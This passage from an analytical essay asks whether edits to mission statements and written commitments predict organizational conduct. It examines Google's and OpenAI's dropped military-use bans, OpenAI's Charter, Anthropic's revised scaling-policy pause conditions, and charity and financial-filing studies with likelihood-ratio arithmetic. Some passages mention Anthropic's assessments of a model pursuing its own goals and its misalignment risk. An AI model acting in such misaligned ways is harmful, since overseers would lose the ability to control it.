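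Downes has a point, because a limit that is free to "evolve" could permit almost anything. The statement does refer to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a way to track progress. Mowshowitz called OpenAI's release of perplexity data for its models an excellent sign. If OpenAI commits to a numerical limit and keeps publishing the data, outsiders can check whether the company stays within that limit.

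## Google, OpenAI and Anthropic: changes to specific commitments

Altman's pledge on evaluators' access was a specific commitment: a published promise precise enough for an outsider to tell whether the company broke it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all withdrawn or loosened such promises since 2024. These changes should predict a company's conduct better than a new mission statement does, because a company that plans to do something it has publicly ruled out has a practical reason to delete the promise first.

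### Google's list of uses it would not pursue

In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, partly to help select targets. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems (EPIC, *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles*, 2025). On February 4, 2025, it removed that promise, titled "AI applications we will not pursue," from its AI Principles, according to *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025).

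The old passage ruled out weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms." In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, according to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025). Google's announcement, *Responsible AI*, also commits the company to assessing whether the benefits of its work "substantially outweigh potential risks." An outsider could have used the old list to determine whether a contract for targeting software was allowed, but the new test depends on Google's own estimate of benefits and risks.

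Google's stated reasons were that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks, and that countries were competing for leadership in AI. Google also wanted companies and democratic governments to work together on AI that "supports national security." Readers could learn more about Google's plans from that last reason than from the deletion. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to the announcement, which did not mention the old promises.

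| Date | Google's defense work and its principles |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Lets the Project Maven contract lapse; publishes the list |
| December 2022 | Becomes one of four suppliers sharing up to $9 billion in Pentagon cloud contracts |
| February 4, 2025 | Deletes the list |
| July 2025 | Signs a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million for AI prototypes |
| February 11, 2026 | Withdraws from a Pentagon drone contest |
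| April 27, 2026 | Agrees to classified military use of its AI |

Google's return to military work began years before it edited its AI principles in 2025. Senator Markey's office criticized the new wording as vague in a letter that cites a 2021 Wired article about Google's improving relations with the Pentagon. The 2018 principles allowed military work other than weapons, so the cloud contract did not obviously break them. The 2025 edit removed the limit on what kind of military work Google could do.

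The later contracts came closer to that limit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on more than 400 pages of records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. In the July 2025 contracts, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making." The intended uses ranged from logistics to "warfighting."

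Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed the classified deal while its researchers were protesting it. The deal allows "any lawful government purpose," according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. An anonymous source said the two sides had agreed that the AI shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but that Google could not veto particular uses. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reports that Google said it was proud to support national security as part of a broad group of companies.

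The drone contest is harder to interpret. It offered $100 million for technology to control swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google entered, succeeded in the first round and then withdrew after an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing," according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. The entry suggests that the edit mattered, since Google would have found it hard to justify entering under the 2018 list, but the withdrawal suggests that some internal limits remained.

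An observer who took the deletion as a sign of closer military work would have been right, about five months before the first contract and almost 15 months before the classified deal. But Google may have decided to seek this work before it changed the text. The deletion also wasn't necessary for a good forecast, since Anthropic and xAI signed the same kind of contract in July 2025 without having deleted a pledge like Google's. Albon (2025) reported the four awards together in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. The Pentagon's demand for AI probably explains more of the awards than any company's wording does.

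Google's employees also had less influence than in 2018. Nearly 600 signed an open letter against the classified deal, but management went ahead, according to Fortune (2026). The list's removal may have weakened their case, since they could no longer quote a company promise that ruled out weapons. Turner, a researcher who opposed the deal from inside, reports in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, insisted the AI principles "haven't changed." That can be true only of the 2025 text, because the principles have changed since 2018.

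### OpenAI's ban on military uses

OpenAI had made a similar deletion a year earlier in its usage policies, which set rules for how customers may use its products. Until January 10, 2024, the policies banned "military and warfare" uses. The rewritten version dropped that phrase but still prohibited customers from developing weapons or harming people. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work fit its mission. As an example, it cited cybersecurity tools it was already working on with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, so a little of the national security work had begun before the policy changed.

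Most of OpenAI's military work came after it changed its policy on military use. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve defenses against drones. It won a Pentagon contract in July 2025. It also agreed to supply models for classified use before Google did. On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon announced that it was adding ChatGPT to its general AI portal, alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

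The old wording would have ruled out nearly all of this. OpenAI could hardly forbid its customers to use its products for military purposes while selling to the military itself, so the deletion was useful evidence that it might take defense contracts. The deletion gave little indication of when, since the Anduril partnership came 11 months later.

The surviving ban on weapons is also imprecise. According to BGR, OpenAI was among the companies that passed the first round of the drone contest. People could reasonably disagree about whether software that relays a spoken order to a drone counts as part of a weapon, but the earlier ban on "military and warfare" clearly covered it.

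### The Charter's promise to assist a rival

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI's stated reason is that a late race to AGI might leave too little time for safety precautions.

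The principles that Altman published on April 26, 2026, omit this promise. In the closest passage, OpenAI says it expects periods when it will have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such collaboration would be a much smaller sacrifice than ceasing to compete with a rival and helping it succeed.

Euronews (2026) went too far in concluding that OpenAI "will no longer step aside," because the promise still stands. Altman neither withdrew the Charter nor mentioned it, and OpenAI still had it on its website after he published the new principles. The restructuring terms also still bind the company to the Charter's principles. However, the omission suggests that OpenAI's leaders no longer consider the promise central. Altman promised in the same text to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change,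 but he did not explain this omission.

An outsider would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken the promise. Its probability and deadline make it look specific, but OpenAI judges which rivals are "value-aligned" and how close they are to AGI. If its executives always believe they are ahead, the condition is never met. OpenAI was competing hard with Anthropic and others before April 2026 and still is, so the omission has not yet marked a change in conduct.

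### Anthropic's conditions for pausing

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consists largely of if-then commitments. For instance, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The company grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, such as ASL-2 and the more demanding ASL-3. It also committed to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time.

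Anthropic made two edits in 2025 shortly before it first had to meet ASL-3. On March 31 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below. On May 14 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The only insiders the old version excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state, while the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the release of Claude Opus 4.

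Anthropic called the May edit minor. It argued in the policy's changelog that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger was large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. That may be right, but Anthropic had been planning its ASL-3 safeguards since at least October 2024, so it was almost certainly close to declaring that it met the standard when it made the standard easier to meet. It is unclear whether Anthropic would have failed the earlier version.

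The largest revision took effect on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, compares the old and new conditions for pausing.

| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | When its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities | An "extreme emergency," such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a catastrophe |
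| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | When it could not provide the safeguards required at a threshold | A rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 onward (February 2026) | For a "highly capable" model, if Anthropic has a clear lead or all relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it has not yet matched | The duty to delay lapses if Anthropic loses its lead |

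Because of the exception in version 2.0, Anthropic had never promised to stop regardless of what its rivals did. But Williams and Freund point out that many people took the commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Under the third version, Anthropic starts with looser safeguards and must tighten them only under certain conditions, whereas before it would have started with strict ones and could relax them if rivals were careless.

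Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. It cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible." In the policy itself, Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

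The old policy may also have discouraged honesty. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold could force a company to stop work, its staff have a reason to conclude that the model falls just short. Williams and Freund find this argument persuasive and think it better to admit constraints than to keep a promise the company would not honor. They still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will weaken theirs.

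In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. If a safety promise is meant to restrain a company when rivals press ahead, withdrawing it because rivals are pressing ahead removes the restraint in the situation it was meant for. Anthropic's best answer is that it had reserved the right to respond to careless rivals since 2023, and in broader terms since 2024. This is a better defense against the charge that it broke its commitments than against the charge that it let people believe they were firmer.

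### Decisions after the revision

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic also made an early version of a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, available for internal use. Anthropic says in the model's system card, a report on its tests and risks, that early signs in training had pointed to very strong capabilities. The company therefore knew, while it was revising its rules, that an unusually powerful model was coming.

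The old text would have required Anthropic to decide whether Mythos could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If it could, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had mitigated the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult." The new policy replaced this threshold with a much higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic judged that Mythos did not meet the new threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

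So the edit spared Anthropic a difficult decision it would have faced almost immediately. The old policy might still not have stopped Mythos, because Anthropic might have found that the model fell below the old threshold, or made the required case. Anthropic did publish a separate assessment of the risk from misaligned behavior, and judged that risk to be very low but higher than for previous models.

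Anthropic's conduct was also stricter than its policy in two respects. It reviewed Mythos's alignment for 24 hours before widespread internal use, the first time it had held such a review. It then released the model only to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, and stated that its policy had not required this restriction. Anthropic did not release its next major model as fast as possible, so the dropped pause commitment would have been a poor basis for predicting that it would.

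Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 8. One edit clarified that it could still pause voluntarily. Others changed the thresholds, which can matter as much as changing the promise attached to them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), AI-driven research counts as dramatic acceleration only if the overall pace of progress doubles. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its earlier pace without AI tools, but the tools keep it steady. AI has then doubled the speed of research without crossing this part of the threshold. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace is weak evidence of it. A model would also cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost.

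Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons on May 26. In the Mythos Preview system card, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The revised version covers models that can functionally substitute for scarce experts, with damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The change seems to raise the level of capability required but lower the level of damage. In a later system card, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of the revised threshold because it could not functionally replace scarce experts. That judgment does not establish whether the model would have crossed the earlier threshold.

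### How well companies keep their commitments

Anthropic has sometimes changed a rule after failing to follow it. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Outsiders learned of these failures only because the company reported them. Anthropic considered the risk minimal. The new version of the policy extended the deadline to six months, which Anthropic said would prevent rushed evaluations.

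Outsiders found a possible breach of the third version within weeks. The policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of risks when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on an online forum, argues that Anthropic probably broke this rule. Anthropic published the discussion on April 7, but some partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks. The policy did not define public deployment, so Anthropic could reply that access for a few partners didn't count. The author finds that distinction unprincipled, but is less concerned about any danger from the lapse itself than about the poor procedure it suggests.

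A second deadline was even harder to check. Anthropic had to publish within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. It published 42 days after internal use of Mythos began, but the policy set no date for making that determination, so the author leaves open whether Anthropic broke the rule. On May 26, Anthropic refined its rules for such updates.

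Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned eight commitments that companies had made to the US government from 2023 onward into a detailed rubric, then graded 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, the files that someone would need to steal to copy a model. They averaged 17% in this area, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

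These scores measure disclosure more directly than conduct, much like the ESG ratings of the Business Roundtable's signatories. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about how it does so scores zero on weight security, even though it may have good security reasons for not disclosing its defenses. The scores also cover only the promises in the rubric. OpenAI's 83% doesn't reflect its deletion of a ban on military use, because the ban was never one of its commitments to the White House. The study also graded companies at only one point in time, so it can't show whether those that later weakened a commitment had been keeping it until then.

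## How much weight a change of wording deserves

The evidence can help readers judge how much an edit to an organization's mission statement should change their expectations of it. But researchers have measured different texts against different kinds of conduct, and often did not establish whether the text or the conduct came first.

### The cases compared

| Case | Text | Conduct or result measured | Did the text come first? | Finding |
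|---|---|---|---|---|
| 136 Canadian firms (Bart and Baetz) | Having a mission statement; aligning the firm with it | Sales, profits and executives' ratings | Not tested | No link with having one; some links with alignment |
| 83 North American organizations (Bart and colleagues) | Commitment to the mission; alignment with it | Employee behavior, as managers reported it | Not tested | Positive link |
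| Business Roundtable signatories | Joint statement of purpose | Legal violations and emissions | Yes | No clear improvement relative to peers, apart from some evidence of lower total emissions |
| Minneapolis–St. Paul charities (Koch and colleagues) | Fields named in the mission | Services that managers called priorities | No, same year | Close match in clearly defined fields |
| Bay Area charities | Orientation toward the needy, which is broader than wording | Spending in a recession | Yes | Higher spending |
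| International charities (Berlan) | Edits to the purpose on tax returns | Program changes and spending | No, mostly same year | Rewording and program changes tended to coincide |
| 199 microfinance lenders | Social purposes named in the mission | Loan sizes and types of client | Not tested | Close match |
| 66 converted microfinance lenders | Legal form, not the mission | Loan sizes and interest rates | Yes | Larger loans and lower rates |
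| OpenAI's tax return | Deletion of "safely" | Safety decisions | Dates known, one case | No clear link |
| Google's and OpenAI's bans on military uses | Deletion of specific bans | Defense work | Dates known, two cases | More defense work followed |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Looser conditions for pausing | Model releases | Dates known, one case | Next major release was more cautious than the policy required |

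The closest matches between mission statements and conduct come from studies that compared the two at about the same time. These studies are good evidence that a specific mission statement describes an organization's current work, but much weaker evidence about what a change in its wording means.

The Business Roundtable research is the only large study in the table that follows organizations from a new statement of purpose to their later conduct, but the companies signed a joint statement and did not have to edit their own missions. The cases that start with an edit each involve a single company. They became well known partly because of what happened next, while a company that deletes a ban and then does nothing unusual gets little attention, so these cases may make edits look more predictive than they are.

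### What makes an edit informative

An edit can reveal a change of plans only if the old text ruled out something that the organization now wants to do. Google's list of AI applications it would not pursue included weapons, but a promise to benefit humanity rules out very little. A company can leave that wording alone through almost any change of strategy, and a decision to reword it doesn't show that the strategy has changed.

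The consequences of breaking a promise also matter, because an organization that can safely ignore a sentence has no need to delete it. OpenAI's charity kept its phrase about financial return for years after its business took on investors. Ignoring the ban would have been riskier for Google, since its employees could have quoted it against a new Pentagon contract.

If a court or regulator can enforce a text, an edit changes what the organization may do, whatever its leaders intend. Converting a microfinance charity into a company gives shareholders power over its lending, which may be why loans tended to be larger afterward. Enforceable texts can also stay the same for legal reasons while conduct changes, so the absence of an edit is less informative.

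Finally, the weight an edit deserves depends on who prompted it. The redesigned tax form of 2008 and the political pressure of 2025 both gave charities a reason to reword their missions whether or not their work was changing. An edit made without outside prompting is more likely to reflect a decision about the organization's work, although it may only reflect a new communications director's preferences.

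The cases can't show how much each feature matters, because the features tend to occur together. Google's list was specific and damaging to break, and no regulator had asked the company to change it. The Pentagon was also buying from several AI developers at the time, including some that had not deleted such a ban.

### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio makes these judgments more precise. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. For an edit and a change in conduct, it is:

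$$\text{likelihood ratio}=\frac{P(\text{edit, if conduct is changing})}{P(\text{edit, if conduct is not changing})}$$

A ratio of 1 means the edit is equally likely whether or not conduct changes, so it should not change anyone's mind. For any other ratio, an observer takes the odds they gave to a change in conduct before seeing the edit and multiplies them by the ratio to get the odds after seeing it.

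Berlan's preliminary sample covers 48 charities and 520 organization-years, each being one charity observed for one year. Charities reworded their purpose in 93 organization-years and changed their programs in 94, or about 18% each. The odds of a program change were 3.1 times as high in years when a charity reworded its purpose as in years when it didn't.

Berlan does not report how often both happened together, but the published figures imply it. If *x* is the number of organization-years with both changes, then 93 − *x* had only a rewording, 94 − *x* had only a program change, and 333 + *x* had neither. The odds ratio is therefore:

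$$\frac{x(333+x)}{(93-x)(94-x)}\approx 3.1$$

The solution is about 32, which fills in the rest of the table.

| | Program change | No program change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 32 | 61 | 93 |
| Not reworded | 62 | 365 | 427 |
| Total | 94 | 426 | 520 |

Charities reworded their purpose in 32 of the 94 years with a program change (34%) and in 61 of the 426 years without one (14%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.4.

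Before we know whether a charity has reworded its purpose, the odds of a program change are 94 to 426, or about 0.22. A rewording multiplies those odds by 2.4, to about 0.52, which raises the probability of a program change in the same year from about 18% to about 34%. If the charity has not reworded its purpose, the probability falls only to about 15%.

The odds ratio of 3.1 compares years that had a rewording with years that had none, but the starting odds average over both. Multiplying the starting odds by that ratio, which would give 41%, would therefore be a mistake.

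A likelihood ratio of 2.4 is useful but modest. An observer who predicted a program change after every rewording would have been wrong in 61 of 93 cases. The observer would also have missed 62 of the 94 program changes, which happened in years without a rewording.

Even these figures overstate how well an outsider could forecast. The sample is small and preliminary, and the range of odds ratios reasonably compatible with the data, 1.5 to 6.2, would put the final probability between 24% and 46%. Berlan also adjusted the odds ratio for other factors, such as the year and changes of leadership, but the calculation treats it as unadjusted. The unadjusted association may have been stronger, since charities tended to change several things at once.

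The most serious limitation is that the new wording and the new program appear on the same return, so anyone who can see the wording can usually see the program too and doesn't need to forecast it. Because Berlan did not test whether rewording came before program changes, the likelihood ratio for next year's programs could be close to 1.

Berlan also looked at whether revenue rose after charities changed their missions. *Financial Impact of Nonprofit Organizational Change*, a research poster based on 15 years of data from the same 152 charities, found no clear evidence of a short-term increase. This suggests that charities hoping to attract money by rewording their missions were often disappointed, but it doesn't show whether their programs changed.

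### A new form and a deleted ban

The same method works for other edits, but the figures have to be assumed because nobody has measured them. Suppose the 48 charities receive a new tax form, and half of those that would otherwise have kept their wording rewrite it because of the form. The share that reword rises from 34% to 67% among charities with a program change, and from 14% to 57% among the others.

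Suppose a company has publicly ruled out weapons work, and an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that it will take such work within two years. Suppose also that a company planning to take the work has a 60% chance of deleting the ban first, and that a company with no such plan has a 5% chance of deleting it anyway, perhaps while shortening its policies.

| Edit | Chance of the edit if conduct is changing | Chance of the edit if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a change in conduct, before and after seeing the edit |
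|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewording (from Berlan's data) | 34% | 14% | 2.4 | 18% → 34% |
| Rewording after a new form (assumed) | 67% | 57% | 1.2 | 18% → 21% |
| Deletion of a specific ban (assumed) | 60% | 5% | 12 | 20% → 75% |

The new form leads charities to make so many edits unrelated to program changes that the informative ones no longer stand out. Rewording is therefore less informative, even though none of the charities has become less honest. OpenAI's restructuring may have made its mission edit less informative in the same way.

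The result for the deleted ban depends heavily on the assumption that companies with no plans for weapons work delete such bans only 5% of the time. If they do so 20% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls to 3 and the final probability to 43%. An observer should therefore ask how often companies delete old policies for ordinary reasons. Under the original assumptions, a ban that stays in place lowers the probability of weapons work from 20% to about 10%.

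Several edits with a single cause should count once. If a company's lawyers put the same new sentence in its tax return, website and annual report, multiplying the likelihood ratios for each document would treat one decision as three independent pieces of evidence.

### What edits to annual reports predict

Changes in the wording of other kinds of text can predict later results. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, studied the annual and quarterly reports that listed US companies must file with the SEC. The working paper version covers about 87,000 annual and 258,000 quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014.

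Cohen and colleagues compared each report with the one for the same period a year earlier, using four measures of similarity. These included the cosine formula and Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. They then sorted companies into five groups by how much their reports had changed, and followed their share prices.

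Shares in the companies that had changed their reports least outperformed shares in those that had changed them most by 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month, after allowing for standard explanations such as company size. Sales and profits were also lower two quarters after large changes to the text, and there was some evidence that bankruptcies were more common afterwards. The link with share prices remained when Cohen and colleagues excluded mergers and other major events that would force a company to rewrite its report.

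For example, the medical products company Baxter used the word "recall" 50% more often in its 2009 report, published in February 2010, than in the previous one. Baxter also warned that one of its infusion pumps might lead to "substantial additional charges," where the earlier report had mentioned only "additional charges." About ten weeks later, Baxter recalled the pumps under an agreement with regulators. Its share price had barely moved when the report came out, but fell by more than 20% in the two weeks around the news coverage.

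Cohen and colleagues chose Baxter because it fits their argument, but their broader results show the same delay. On average, share prices did not react when companies published heavily edited reports. The edits predicted returns less well when a larger share of the people who downloaded a report had also downloaded the previous year's. Most investors seem not to have compared the two texts.

Legal liability probably helps explain why these edits are informative. Shareholders can sue a company for hiding bad news, so a company that expects trouble has a strong reason to add a warning, while one that expects no trouble has little reason to alarm its investors. The warning is therefore much more likely if trouble is coming, which gives it a high likelihood ratio. Cohen and colleagues classified 86% of the changes as negative in tone and suggest that the pattern of lawsuits may partly explain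 this.

A mission statement rarely creates this pressure. A charity that plans to close its clinics can leave "health for all" in its mission with little risk of a lawsuit over the omission. It can also change the phrase to "healthier communities" because a trustee prefers how it sounds.

The results for different sections of the reports fit this explanation. Companies made the largest changes to managers' discussion of the year's results, the section where they have the most freedom over what to write. But changes there predicted differences in returns of only 0.11 to 0.22 percentage points a month, compared with as much as 1.88 for changes to the section on risks. The 1.88 figure is the largest of several estimates, and Cohen and colleagues consider the comparison between sections suggestive rather than definitive.

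*Lazy Prices* does not show that a large edit to a mission statement is a bad sign. The average annual report has about 44,000 words, so much has probably happened at a company that rewrites a large part of it, whereas one new adjective can be a large edit to a 20-word sentence. The study also mostly measured outcomes, and its results are averages across thousands of reports. A difference of half a percentage point a month is valuable to an investor who holds hundreds of stocks, but tiny compared with the normal swings in any one company's share price.

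The risk of lawsuits may also make added warnings more informative than deleted ones. Cohen and colleagues cite a study by Nelson and Pritchard, who found that companies at greater risk of being sued revised their cautionary language more, but did not remove it when the risk fell. Anyone judging Google could compare the risk sections in successive annual reports from its parent company, Alphabet. A new warning about military contracts, for example, would deserve attention even if Google's principles hadn't changed.

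### Whether these studies apply to AI developers

One objection is that AI developers are too few and too unusual for research on charities and microfinance lenders to be much use. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and they raise billions of dollars at a time. Anthropic revised one safety policy five times in less than five months. A large AI developer probably has lawyers who check every word, so its edits may be more deliberate and more informative than a charity's.

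The objection is right that the likelihood ratio of 2.4 should not be applied to OpenAI or Google, because it describes 48 charities and their tax returns. But a deliberate edit doesn't necessarily reflect a change in conduct, since lawyers may remove a phrase only because critics have quoted it.

The reasons for caution apply to any organization, since any organization can leave an unenforced sentence out of date or reword its mission to please an outside audience. If AI developers are too different for the research to apply, observers have no measured likelihood ratio for the developers' edits. That doesn't make the edits strong evidence, and it gives observers more reason to study what the particular company has done.

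One advantage of having only three AI developers to study is that an observer can read most of what they publish, along with court testimony and reports from outside evaluators. An observer couldn't follow the internal decisions of 152 charities this closely.

### Whether waiting for conduct means learning too late

A stronger objection is that observers who wait to judge a developer by its conduct may learn that it has decided to take more risks only after an accident has done serious harm. On this view, people should respond to weak warnings because strong ones may come too late.

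This is a good argument for taking precautions, but it doesn't make an edit more informative. Suppose an outside audit costs $1 million and would prevent a $100 million loss if a company is about to abandon a safety rule. The audit is worthwhile if the probability that the company is about to do so is above 1%. If that probability was already 18%, the audit was worth doing before the company edited anything, and an edit that raises it to 21% doesn't change the decision. If the audit instead costs $20 million, the threshold is 20%, and the same edit would justify the audit.

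Where the possible harm is very large, regulators and customers should have safeguards in place all the time. A safeguard that starts only when someone notices a change in a mission statement would miss every organization that changes its conduct without changing the wording, as the charity Water For People did.

Waiting for conduct can also leave time to act before harm occurs, because organizations usually hire people, move money and negotiate contracts before the consequences appear. Microfinance lenders' finances, for instance, began to change about three years before they legally became companies. The objection to waiting is strongest where this early conduct is hidden. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to their tests more than three weeks before the company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders who didn't know about the link could not have acted on it, which is a reason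 to demand inspections and prompt incident reporting.

### What to check after an edit

An observer should start by reading the complete old and new texts, since a word removed from one sentence may still appear in the next. Searching older documents for the new wording also helps. If the organization has used it for years, the edit is probably routine. The legally binding version deserves particular attention, as does any outside event that could have prompted the change.

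It is best to decide what would count as a change in conduct before looking for one, because otherwise almost any later event can look like confirmation. If a charity's new mission statement seems to give adult classes less priority, an observer might write down that spending on them should fall by at least a quarter within two years. Similar organizations that did not change their wording provide a comparison.

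After a charity rewords its mission statement, its next few tax returns will show whether money has moved between its main programs. AI developers publish much less, so an observer may have to ask how much of their computing power and research spending goes to safety. Total safety spending can mislead if the whole company is growing. If it rises from $50 million to $60 million while research spending doubles, safety's share of research spending has fallen by 40%.

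A new job title or a disbanded team may mean little if the same people keep doing the same work. Readers can learn more from how many people do that work, whom they report to, and whether the organization replaces those who leave. Job advertisements can also help, since an organization starting a new kind of work usually has to recruit for it.

**Decision rights** are the rules about who can approve, delay or stop something. If a safety committee could block a product last year but can only give advice this year, that is a substantial change even if the mission is the same. The observer should also ask whether anyone has used the power, because a committee that has never delayed anything may have had no reason to, or may not feel able to.

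Release decisions are especially revealing for an AI developer because delay can cost money and let a rival get ahead. An observer can compare the company's published test results with its own thresholds, then see whether it released the model, restricted it or held it back. One release can have many explanations, so following several is more informative, especially those that come just after a competitor has launched a stronger model.
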